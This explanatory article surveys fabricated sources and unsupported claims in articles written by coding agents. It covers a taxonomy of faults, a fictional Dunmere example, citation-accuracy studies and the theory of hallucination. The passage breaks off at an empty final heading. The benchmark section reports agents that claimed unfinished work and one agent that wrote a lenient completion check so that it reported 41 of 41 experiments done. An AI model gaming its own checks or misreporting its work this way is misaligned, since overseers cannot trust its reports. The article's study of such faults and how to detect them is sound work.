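# Fabricated sources and facts in articles written by coding agents, and how to catch them with deterministic checks

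## What fabrication looks like in an article written by a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and writing files, running commands and often searching the web until it has finished a task. Companies built coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for programming, but people now also use them to write articles, reports and documentation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that writing and data analysis made up roughly 10% of sessions in October 2025 and 20% in April 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of Codex users was growing fastest outside software development, where its first users worked, and drafting documents is among the tasks it lists.

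Fabrication is content that a draft presents as fact, or as sourced, although nothing the agent read or recorded supports it. An article written by a coding agent can look well sourced and still cite a paper that does not exist, or cite a real paper for a result it does not contain. *Claim Validation Experiment*, an undated blog post, gives a first-hand account of an article that AI tools helped to draft. The draft seemed properly supported on a first reading, but checking it against the papers revealed overstated findings, wrong sample sizes, a claim attributed to the wrong paper, invented details, and papers that did not exist. When the writer asked the AI to review its own output, it supplied excerpts that were not in the papers.

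### From search to draft

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the Codex agent works. The program around the model combines its instructions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message.

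When an agent writes an article, the early rounds are mostly searches and page fetches, and the text of each page goes into the prompt. Later rounds write the draft to a file, and some may run a command on it to count its words, test its links or look for a phrase. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists verifying results as a phase of the work, along with gathering context and taking action. Its examples of verification are test runs on code, and an article has no test suite unless someone writes one.

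Bolin defines a model's context window as the maximum number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) it can use in a single call, including both input and output. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, which may be enough to fill the window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter list of items. Claude Code writes a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. The exact wording of a page the agent read at the start could be lost too, and the draft may still cite that page.

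A coding agent's article differs from a chatbot's answer mainly because the agent uses tools and writes to a file, though chatbots also use tools. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. The file matters most here because the draft is saved as text, so a program can read it before any person does, and the agent can run that program itself.

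### Claims, citations and the source list

A claim is a statement in the draft that can be true or false and that a source could support. A sentence may contain several claims, but *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) more simply treats each sentence as one claim. It pairs sentences with citations using a parser, a program that splits text by its markup without a language model. A citation links a claim to a source. It consists of an identifier such as S3 and any author, title or date the draft gives with it.

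The source list is the fixed set of references that a draft may cite. Each entry has an identifier, bibliographic details and a copy of the source's text, saved when someone collected it. Checks compare claims with this stored text because the live page may have changed since. *Claim Validation Experiment* uses a small version of this list, a structured file that pairs every claim with its source's identifier and a verbatim excerpt. One entry pairs a claim about psychological safety and learning in teams with the sentence that reports the association in a study of 51 work teams.

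A deterministic check is a program that applies fixed rules, without a language model, and always gives the same result for the same input. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built one to check the numbers in research papers written by AI agents, and they value it because anyone can audit its behaviour and reproduce it exactly. A model-based check, in which a language model judges whether a source supports a claim, is less consistent. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, found that four models approved the same distorted sentence more often after the surrounding prose was reworded.

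### The kinds of fabrication

An invented source is a cited work or address that does not exist. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, audited the reference lists of 50 survey papers and found a citation to a demonstration paper by "The AI Guy" that could not be traced. Most invented sources look more credible. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes suspected cases in the medical literature with plausible titles, plausible author names and identifiers that lead to unrelated papers.

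A chimeric reference combines parts of real publications. Each field looks correct by itself, but together they describe no real publication. For example, one of the surveys in İlter's audit cites Self-Refine, a real paper by Madaan and colleagues, with the correct preprint number but an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A reader who looks up the number finds a real paper and may stop checking. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a taxonomy of 100 fabricated citations, calls this pattern "identifier hijacking". *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes references that borrow smaller parts, with surnames from the right research area recombined into author lists that belong to no paper, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones.

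An altered quotation is text in quotation marks that doesn't exactly match the source. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models that had to extract parents' concerns, in the parents' own words, from interview transcripts. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, copied fewer than half of the quotations exactly. However, the instructions did not require verbatim copying, and some of the differences were only in punctuation.

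A misattributed number is a real figure that the draft reports for the wrong group, quantity, experiment or run. In one paper from Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample, an agent gave 1.57 as a quantum circuit's overhead multiplier, but the 1.57 in its files was the running time of one step in seconds. Other papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a baseline's result as the new method's.

An unsupported claim cites a real source that does not contain it. The difference between the claim and the source can be small. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe answers that take a claim from the source but drop a critical qualifier, reverse its direction, or put it in a context that changes its meaning. Kaliutau gives the example of a mineral sample with "roughly 1.5 percent" water, which an edit turns into "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent fits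 the original but makes the edit false. Onweller and colleagues score separately whether a link works, whether the page is on the topic, and whether it supports the stated facts. An unsupported claim can score well on the first two.

An uncited claim needs a source and has none, though it may be true. In the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues read by hand, some numbers were values the agent had computed while writing but hadn't saved anywhere. A reader can't tell such a number from one with no calculation behind it.

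None of these terms implies an intent to deceive. Comparing a draft with its sources measures accuracy, which is separate from honesty, meaning whether a model states what it believes. The taxonomy in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* sorts citations by how they deviate from legitimate ones, which is not evidence of motive, although the paper's description of some citations as ones that "strategically corrupt" real details suggests a plan. İlter is more careful, noting that you can't tell from references how they were produced, and that an author working from memory or with a faulty reference manager could make some of the same errors. One survey in the audit credits a *Nature* feature to "Jo, A.", apparently a garbled version of the illustrator's name, Pawel Jońca, picked up from automatically harvested records.

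Alfaqeeh and colleagues use "fabrication" in a narrower sense, only for numbers that no run produced, and distinguish it from misattribution. They don't apply the word even to the six numbers in their sample that have no source in the files, because an agent may have computed a value without saving it. The broader sense includes misattribution, because nothing the agent read supports the number as the draft states it.

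### The Dunmere example

The town of Dunmere and the sources, people and figures in this example are fictional. A coding agent must write a short article about the town's heat pumps from five stored sources.

| Identifier | Bibliographic details | Relevant stored text |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Dunmere Town Council, *Heat Pump Programme: Report for 2024* | "Contractors fitted 312 heat pumps in Dunmere during 2024." |
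| S2 | *Dunmere Courier*, interview with the engineer Joan Petrie (2025) | "The pumps paid off faster than we planned." |
| S3 | A. Brandreth, *Heating in Dunmere Homes: A Household Survey* (2025) | "We had replies from 640 households. Satisfaction stood at 41% among tenants and 58% among homeowners." |
| S4 | County Energy Office, *Guide to the Home Heating Grant* (2024) | "The grant pays up to half of a household's installation costs." |
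| S5 | T. Moxon, *Winter Load on the Dunmere Network* (2025) | "Dunmere had no power cuts in January." |

The agent's draft makes eight claims, of which (g) and (h) are sound.

| Claim | Wording in the draft | Citation in the draft | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A heat pump cut the average heating bill by a third. | S7 | Faulty: invented source |
| (b) | The household survey drew 640 replies. | S3, as T. Moxon, *Dunmere Home Heating Report* | Faulty: chimeric reference |
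| (c) | The engineer Joan Petrie said the pumps "paid for themselves within a year". | S2 | Faulty: altered quotation |
| (d) | 41% of homeowners were satisfied. | S3 | Faulty: misattributed number |
| (e) | The grant paid half of every household's costs. | S4 | Faulty: unsupported claim |
| (f) | Heat pumps now warm 23% of the town's homes. | None | Faulty: uncited claim |
| (g) | Contractors fitted 312 heat pumps in 2024. | S1 | Sound |
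| (h) | The town's electricity stayed on all through January. | S5 | Sound |

The statement in (b) is true and S3 supports it, but the reference is wrong because it combines S3's identifier with S5's author and a title that neither work has. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a bibliographic database may still corrupt the details while processing the search results. If the draft had changed only a word of the title, İlter would probably class the entry as altered metadata rather than fabrication. Where to draw that line is partly a matter of taste, and the repair is the same either way.

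### Comparing strings and judging meaning

A program that compares strings (sequences of characters) can catch four of the six faults. For the heating-bill claim (a), it searches the five identifiers on the list for S7 and does not find it. The draft is therefore not allowed to cite that work, though it might exist. For the survey reference (b), the program compares the author and title in the draft with those in the entry for S3, and they differ. For Petrie's words (c), it searches the stored text of S2 for the quoted phrase, which is not there.

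The uncited statistic (f) is nearly as easy to catch, since a program can search for sentences with a percentage and no identifier. This works in the Dunmere article because every claim there needs its own citation. The parser of Onweller and colleagues lets a citation at the end of a passage cover the uncited sentences before it, and under that rule the next sentence's citation would also cover the 23%. An uncited claim without a figure, such as that residents welcomed the scheme, is harder to catch because someone first has to decide that it needs a source.

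The satisfaction figure (d) lies in between. S3 contains "41%", so a check that looks only for the number passes the claim. A plain value search likewise accepted most of the unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample. The program also has to compare the words around the number, which works here because the draft and S3 both use the word "homeowners", and S3 attaches it to 58%. If the draft had said "owner-occupiers", a string comparison would have needed a list of synonyms to match the groups.

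Checking the grant claim (e) requires a judgement about meaning. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) likewise says that lookups can test whether a reference exists and whether its details match, but deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes semantic judgement. Kaliutau suggests a useful way to make that judgement, by looking for a situation that the source permits and the draft rules out. For example, S4 allows for a household that got a third of its costs back, but the draft's "half of every household's costs" rules it out.

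A program could flag any claim that drops a listed qualifier such as "up to", but it would also flag "at most half", which means the same as the source. Counting the words a claim shares with its source works worse, because the faulty grant claim repeats "grant", "half", "household's" and "costs" from S4, while the sound claim (h), that the electricity stayed on all through January, shares only "January" with the sentence that supports it.

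## How often agents fabricate, and which kind is most common

An agent that can search the web is much more likely to misreport a real source than to cite one that does not exist. In tests, about 0.1% to 13% of the web addresses that AI systems cited looked invented. When researchers checked leading models' claims against the cited pages, the pages did not support 23% to 61% of the claims.

These figures come from studies of research reports, chatbot answers, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, not ordinary articles by coding agents. The studies also counted different things, from single addresses to whole articles. The Dunmere draft has one fault of each kind, so it doesn't show the usual mix either. A real draft would probably have several claims like (e), about the grant, for every invented source like S7.

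### Invented web addresses

In April 2026, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to 100 research questions (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*). If a page failed to load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy, they classed its address as hallucinated. An archived copy meant that the page had existed and later gone offline. The hallucinated share ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Google's deep research agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

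Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report, much as a coding agent does for an article. The other eight searched once and answered. Together, the two agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, and the eight simpler systems invented 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied 11,309 of the two agents' 15,430 addresses, so their combined rate mostly reflects one product. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower share than six of the eight simpler systems, so the study is weak evidence that agents in general invent more.

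It also shows that a dead link doesn't prove that the source was invented. About 10% of the addresses from OpenAI's agent failed to load, but the archive had copies of roughly two-thirds of those pages. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, the archive had no copy of any page that failed.

Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 links from answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave to experts' questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of these links failed, counting failures for any reason. The rate varied widely by subject, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. All the models in both sets are now old. Most of the first ten systems date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them more than once.

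Newer figures come from *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers obtained the chat histories of 613 people who used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek, and classed about 2% of the cited addresses as hallucinated. They also gave 1,000 of the users' prompts to models released between February and May 2026. The same test classed as hallucinated 1 of the 534 addresses cited by GPT-5.3, 6 of the 4,406 cited by Grok 4.3 and 121 of the 6,790 cited by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

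The rate may well have fallen, but the earlier figure of 3–13% and the newer one of 2% or less are not directly comparable. The newer test counts an address only if the server reports that the page does not exist, whereas Rao and colleagues also counted most other errors and failed connections. The two tests also used different questions.

In the newer data, from donated chats, 3,387 of the 3,482 "hallucinated" addresses had appeared in the search results that the model received, so the model did not invent them. Most of these pages probably existed once, but the archive never saved them. Only 95 of about 184,000 cited addresses failed the test without having come from a search. The same gap in the archive could inflate the older rates, although Rao and colleagues describe theirs as a lower bound. In reference lists, errors in reading PDFs can look just like invented references, which is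 why İlter withdrew an earlier estimate of 17.0%.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues published their comparison of 14 models in May 2026. Each model ran inside the same kind of research agent, which searched the web and wrote cited reports on 130 questions. A program then fetched every cited page. A language model judged whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the sentence, and the researchers calibrated the second judgement by reviewing 50 to 100 verdicts by hand. These are the results for the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI:

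| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
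| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The links nearly always lead to a working page, and usually a relevant one, but that is weak evidence that the claims have support. GPT-5.4 had no broken links, yet more than half of its claims lacked support. For Codex, the entry closest to a coding agent, almost 97% of links worked and about 54% of claims had support, though the researchers ran it in their own research agent and not in the program that OpenAI's customers use.

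Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. How much a model cites may be part of the reason, since OpenAI's models cited the most and tended to score lower. Support also fell as the agent searched more. The three open-weight models produced a properly cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions. All of these models are at least a generation old, so the exact scores matter less than the differences between the columns.

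The scoring probably overstates the number of unsupported claims, because it counted a claim as unsupported whenever the judge was uncertain. The parser also applies each citation to the uncited sentences before it, so a claim with a missing citation, like the 23% in the Dunmere draft, can count as unsupported.

A failed check does not always mean that the model made something up. Amani and colleagues split chatbot answers into small claims and searched all the retrieved pages for support. The citation directly after a claim supported 30% to 46% of claims, and another citation in the same answer supported many more. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% had support only in pages that the model had retrieved but did not cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with human annotators on 93% of a small sample.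 Some claims that fail the check are therefore true but have the wrong citation, and an editor could repair them by citing the right page.

### The same contrast in Wikipedia articles

Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, counted both kinds of fault in the same articles. Its staff used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check the 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022, and it flagged 178. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the flagged articles by hand.

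In January 2026, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reported that only 7% of 178 flagged articles contained invented sources, fewer than the organization had expected. More than two-thirds of the 178 failed verification because they contained unsupported claims, and in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed. Articles with unsupported claims therefore outnumbered those with invented sources by roughly ten to one.

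The absolute rate of two-thirds is harder to interpret, because Wiki Education does not report the same check on articles that Pangram did not flag. People misread sources too, so without that comparison nobody can say how much of the rate is due to AI. The text also came from chatbots of mid-2025 or earlier, and mostly from new editors who may have pasted it in without looking at the sources. A coding agent that has fetched the page it cites should do better, but judging by research agents' scores, it will probably still make this kind of mistake often.

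Wiki Education's July 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, reports that the share of student work that Pangram flags has fallen to just above 10% since staff began warning participants. This means fewer students are pasting in chatbot text, but the update gives no new failure rate to show whether that text has become more accurate. Staff still treat a flag as a reason to check the sources, because flagged text so often fails.

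### Scientific papers written by agents

The evidence closest to coding agents comes from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that gave nine agents 15 problems each. Each problem included a scientific paper, its code and data, and a direction for follow-up work that one of the paper's authors had proposed. The agents had to run the experiments and write a new paper for each problem, which produced 135 papers. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues read by hand came from this set. The source behind a claim in these papers is usually the agent's own code, logs and result files.

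A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, compared each paper with that record by answering a list of questions, such as whether the reported numbers trace to the logs. A paper passed the integrity test only if it passed every question, and 21 of the 135 did. Of the 114 that failed, 90 described something different from what the code did, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded results (values typed into the program) as if the program had computed them.

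Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed the verdicts one criterion at a time. Their percentages are shares of the criteria the judge applied, not of papers.

| What the criterion checks | Share failed |
|---|---|
| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| Baseline results are honest | 8% |
| Reporting is not selective | 5% |
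| No results are hard-coded | 1% |

Agents' false claims are typically close to the truth. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine. The agents had done real work but described it wrongly, much like a report that cites a real page for a claim the page doesn't contain. Most of the unsupported numbers in the hand-checked sample were also real values in the wrong place.

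The overall failure rate of 84% exaggerates the problem, because a single failed criterion was enough to fail a paper. Across all papers, the agents met about 80% of the integrity criteria. If papers had needed to meet only 90% of the criteria, 31 would have passed instead of 21. The result also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the official judge had passed 6.

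The agents were poor at catching these faults themselves. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one run, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a completion check that counted only the experiments on that schedule, so the check reported 41 of 41 complete. A citation check would fail in the same way if the agent could build the list of permitted sources from its own draft.

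### How far agents differ

Three of the nine agents wrote all 21 papers that passed, and one of them wrote more than half. The table gives the number of papers out of 15 for each agent, and a paper can have more than one fault.

| Agent | Passed the integrity test | Paper did not match code | Numbers contradicted records | Claimed work not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
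| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra, the judge, also wrote the best papers, but favouritism does not seem to explain the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5, the second judge, failed OpenAI's agents on 1.3% of the integrity criteria, Anthropic's on 8.1% and the open-weight agents on 23.9%. The official judge ranked the three groups in the same order, although 30 papers are too few to be sure.

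Running time does not explain the differences either. The papers that passed took a median of 2.3 hours and those that failed took 9.2, but this is because the slower agents were also less accurate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no link between running time and failure when they compared runs by the same agent. Some of the differences between agents may come from the programs around the models, since most of the agents ran in their own makers' software.

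Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran their deterministic checker, which tries to trace each number to a result file. It traced 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's, about the same as for the six agents with no passing paper. Opus 5.5's result is puzzling, and they suggest that the judge looks at a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 reports correctly. The true gap between Opus 5.5 and the other two is probably smaller than in these figures. On hand-labelled samples, the checker traced only about a third of the numbers that did have a source, so Astra's files seem to be unusually easy for it to trace. It also covered only four of Astra's papers.

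In this benchmark, unlike in the comparison of research agents, the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic did better than their predecessors. Anthropic also describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Such improvements may not carry over to citations. The three factual hallucination benchmarks described in *Honesty & Hallucinations* run without web search or other tools, so they test what a model remembers, and a model that remembers facts well can still misreport a page it has read.

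### Invented references in the scientific literature

Invented sources are the less common fault, but they add up because so many people now write with AI. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large archives. Some real references always fail to match because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models became widespread as a baseline and counted only the excess.

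By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to the end of the year, an estimated 146,932 references in 2025 were invented. The estimate leaves out references that attach false authors to a real title, so many chimeric references would not count.

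These percentages are not error rates for agents, because they count every reference in every paper, most of which probably didn't involve AI, and because people who used AI could remove bad references before submitting. The evidence linking invented references to language models is also indirect. It consists of the timing and a moderate positive correlation, across fields, between invented references and signs of AI writing in abstracts.

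Most of the growth in invented references is in papers that mix a few with many real ones, where they are easy to miss. Papers in which at least half the references match nothing remain rare. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

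## Why generation produces invented sources and facts

Invented sources and unsupported claims seem to have different causes. A model that cites from memory fills gaps with plausible guesses, and there is a mathematical argument for why training leaves such gaps. An agent that searches relies on memory much less, and its errors probably come more from how it reads, condenses and cites pages. The best experimental evidence shows that agents overstate their sources less when they have the full text and are told to make claims only as strong as the text's, and that fewer of their claims are supported when they search more. Most other explanations rest on theory, correlation or plain reasoning.

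### Errors that training leaves behind

A language model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection, a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this stage leads to false statements even if everything in the collection is true. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

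The argument compares writing with an easier task called Is-It-Valid, which is to sort plausible statements into true and false. Half of the statements in the test are true ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training text. The other half are false ones, drawn at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The test counts a statement as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that

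error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a false statement, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

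The factor of two arises because false statements make up half of the test. They have equal shares, so each accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. The model misclassifies a false statement when it generates that statement with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, which is more than twice the statement's share of the test. The model can also misclassify a true statement, by giving it a probability below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, the statements below the threshold have about the same total probability as they do in the training text. The true ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and false ones account for the rest.

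A model that has never seen the birthday of Joan Petrie, the engineer in the Dunmere example, might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so it misclassifies 50%. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

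For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. By that estimate, about 20% of the birthdays that come up next will be new to the model, and it can only guess them.

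"At least 20%" leaves out some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%, the full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and no calibration gap, this comes to about 18%. With a million examples it is only about 8%, so the bound is weak for small collections.

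The proof applies to a model straight after pretraining, and it doesn't show that false statements are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would not be calibrated. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, also treats inevitability as a misconception because models can abstain.

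### Why references need a further explanation

Kalai and Vempala (2024) concluded in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the same argument does not explain invented references, even though titles and author lists also look like arbitrary facts. Authors and institutions want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Few publications should therefore appear only once in the training text, and there is no statistical reason for a model to get the others wrong.

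These errors must have another cause, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity. A model may have far more parameters (the numbers it adjusts in training) than there are articles, but those parameters also have to encode everything else it learns. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues similarly suggest that models represent publications poorly, and note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

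*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for computer science references and found that their accuracy rose strongly with the work's citation count. Above roughly 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the related hypothesis that the same learning process produces both accurate recall and invention, and that which one occurs depends on how often a work appears in the training text.

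If a second mention were enough in practice, recall shouldn't keep improving up to 1,000 citations. This continued improvement fits limited capacity better than missing facts, but it is only a correlation, and citation counts are a rough measure of how often a reference appears in the training data. One conjecture is that partial recall could also explain chimeric references, if a model remembers the common parts of a reference and guesses the rest.

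Memory matters less for an agent that searches. Amani and colleagues found that, depending on the platform, between under 1% and 5% of the addresses chatbots cited came from the model's memory, and the rest came from search results. Unsupported claims are the more common fault, but Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument for why a model must make errors about a text it has in front of it, since one could compare the output with the text and discard whatever doesn't match.

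### Marking schemes that reward a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it more helpful and accurate. This reduces false statements but doesn't eliminate them, and Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks developers use to compare models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the right answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher average score than "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

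A penalty for wrong answers reverses this. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. That score is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table gives the average score of a guess. "I don't know" scores 0 in every column.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
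| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues tested how marking rules affect the score of a more careful model. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions. In the careful version, a model answered each question twice and gave no final answer if it judged that the two disagreed. For GPT-5, this check cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. GPT-5 therefore scores higher without the check when only right answers count. When each error loses a point, it scores 0.28 per question with the check and 0.05 without it. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

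So the usual marking penalises caution. It is less clear whether it also taught these models to guess, because the experiment did not compare models trained under different marking schemes. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, which makes the effect likely.

Telling a model how its answers will be scored helps only partly. When the question included the marking scheme, models declined to answer more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models still scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. An instruction such as "cite a source only if you are sure of it" may well have the same weakness.

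Models often carry some sign that an answer is unreliable. Kalai and Vempala cite studies that detect hallucinations from a model's internal weights, the probabilities of its words, or its answers to further questions. For example, Agrawal and colleagues, who worked on invented references, look for inconsistencies between a model's answers to related questions. However, a sign that researchers can read does not necessarily stop the model from answering.

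Search doesn't remove the incentive either. When a search finds nothing convincing, right-or-wrong marking still favours a guess.

### Instructions that demand a citation

Writing an article can be a similar test for the agent. If the instructions require a source for every sentence, a sentence without one visibly fails, but the heating-bill claim citing S7 looks correct until someone looks for S7 on the list.

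The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect. In the study of GPT-4.1, the model had to return references in a fixed data format without explanations, which ruled out answers such as "I don't know". *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* cites earlier work in which such constraints encouraged invented entries.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction that encourages the opposite. They studied three open-source research systems in which several agents search, take notes and write. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, they told the agent that writes the final report not to use information without a citation, which made it acceptable to leave a claim out. Over 50 questions, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller.

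### Citing after writing

An agent can also write a sentence before looking for a source. If it had written that the grant paid half of every household's costs, a search would quickly find S4, the guide to the grant. S4 covers the same topic, so it is easy to overlook that the agent's sentence omits S4's "up to". This would explain why so many citations lead to a working, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. It would also fit the finding that many claims had support only in a page the model had retrieved but not cited.

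Hirsch and colleagues found that TrajectoryKit, a research system that runs on the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to sources that did not contain them. Its citations supported only 7.1% of the claims that needed them. But the finished text doesn't show whether the agent wrote the numbers before it chose the sources. MS-Agent, another system they studied, plans its report before it searches, so its outline can't depend on what the sources contain.

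Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders of work directly, and Onweller and colleagues summarise the result as a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness. On that account, neither order is better in both respects, so citing afterwards is not simply a mistake.

### Citing pages the agent has not read

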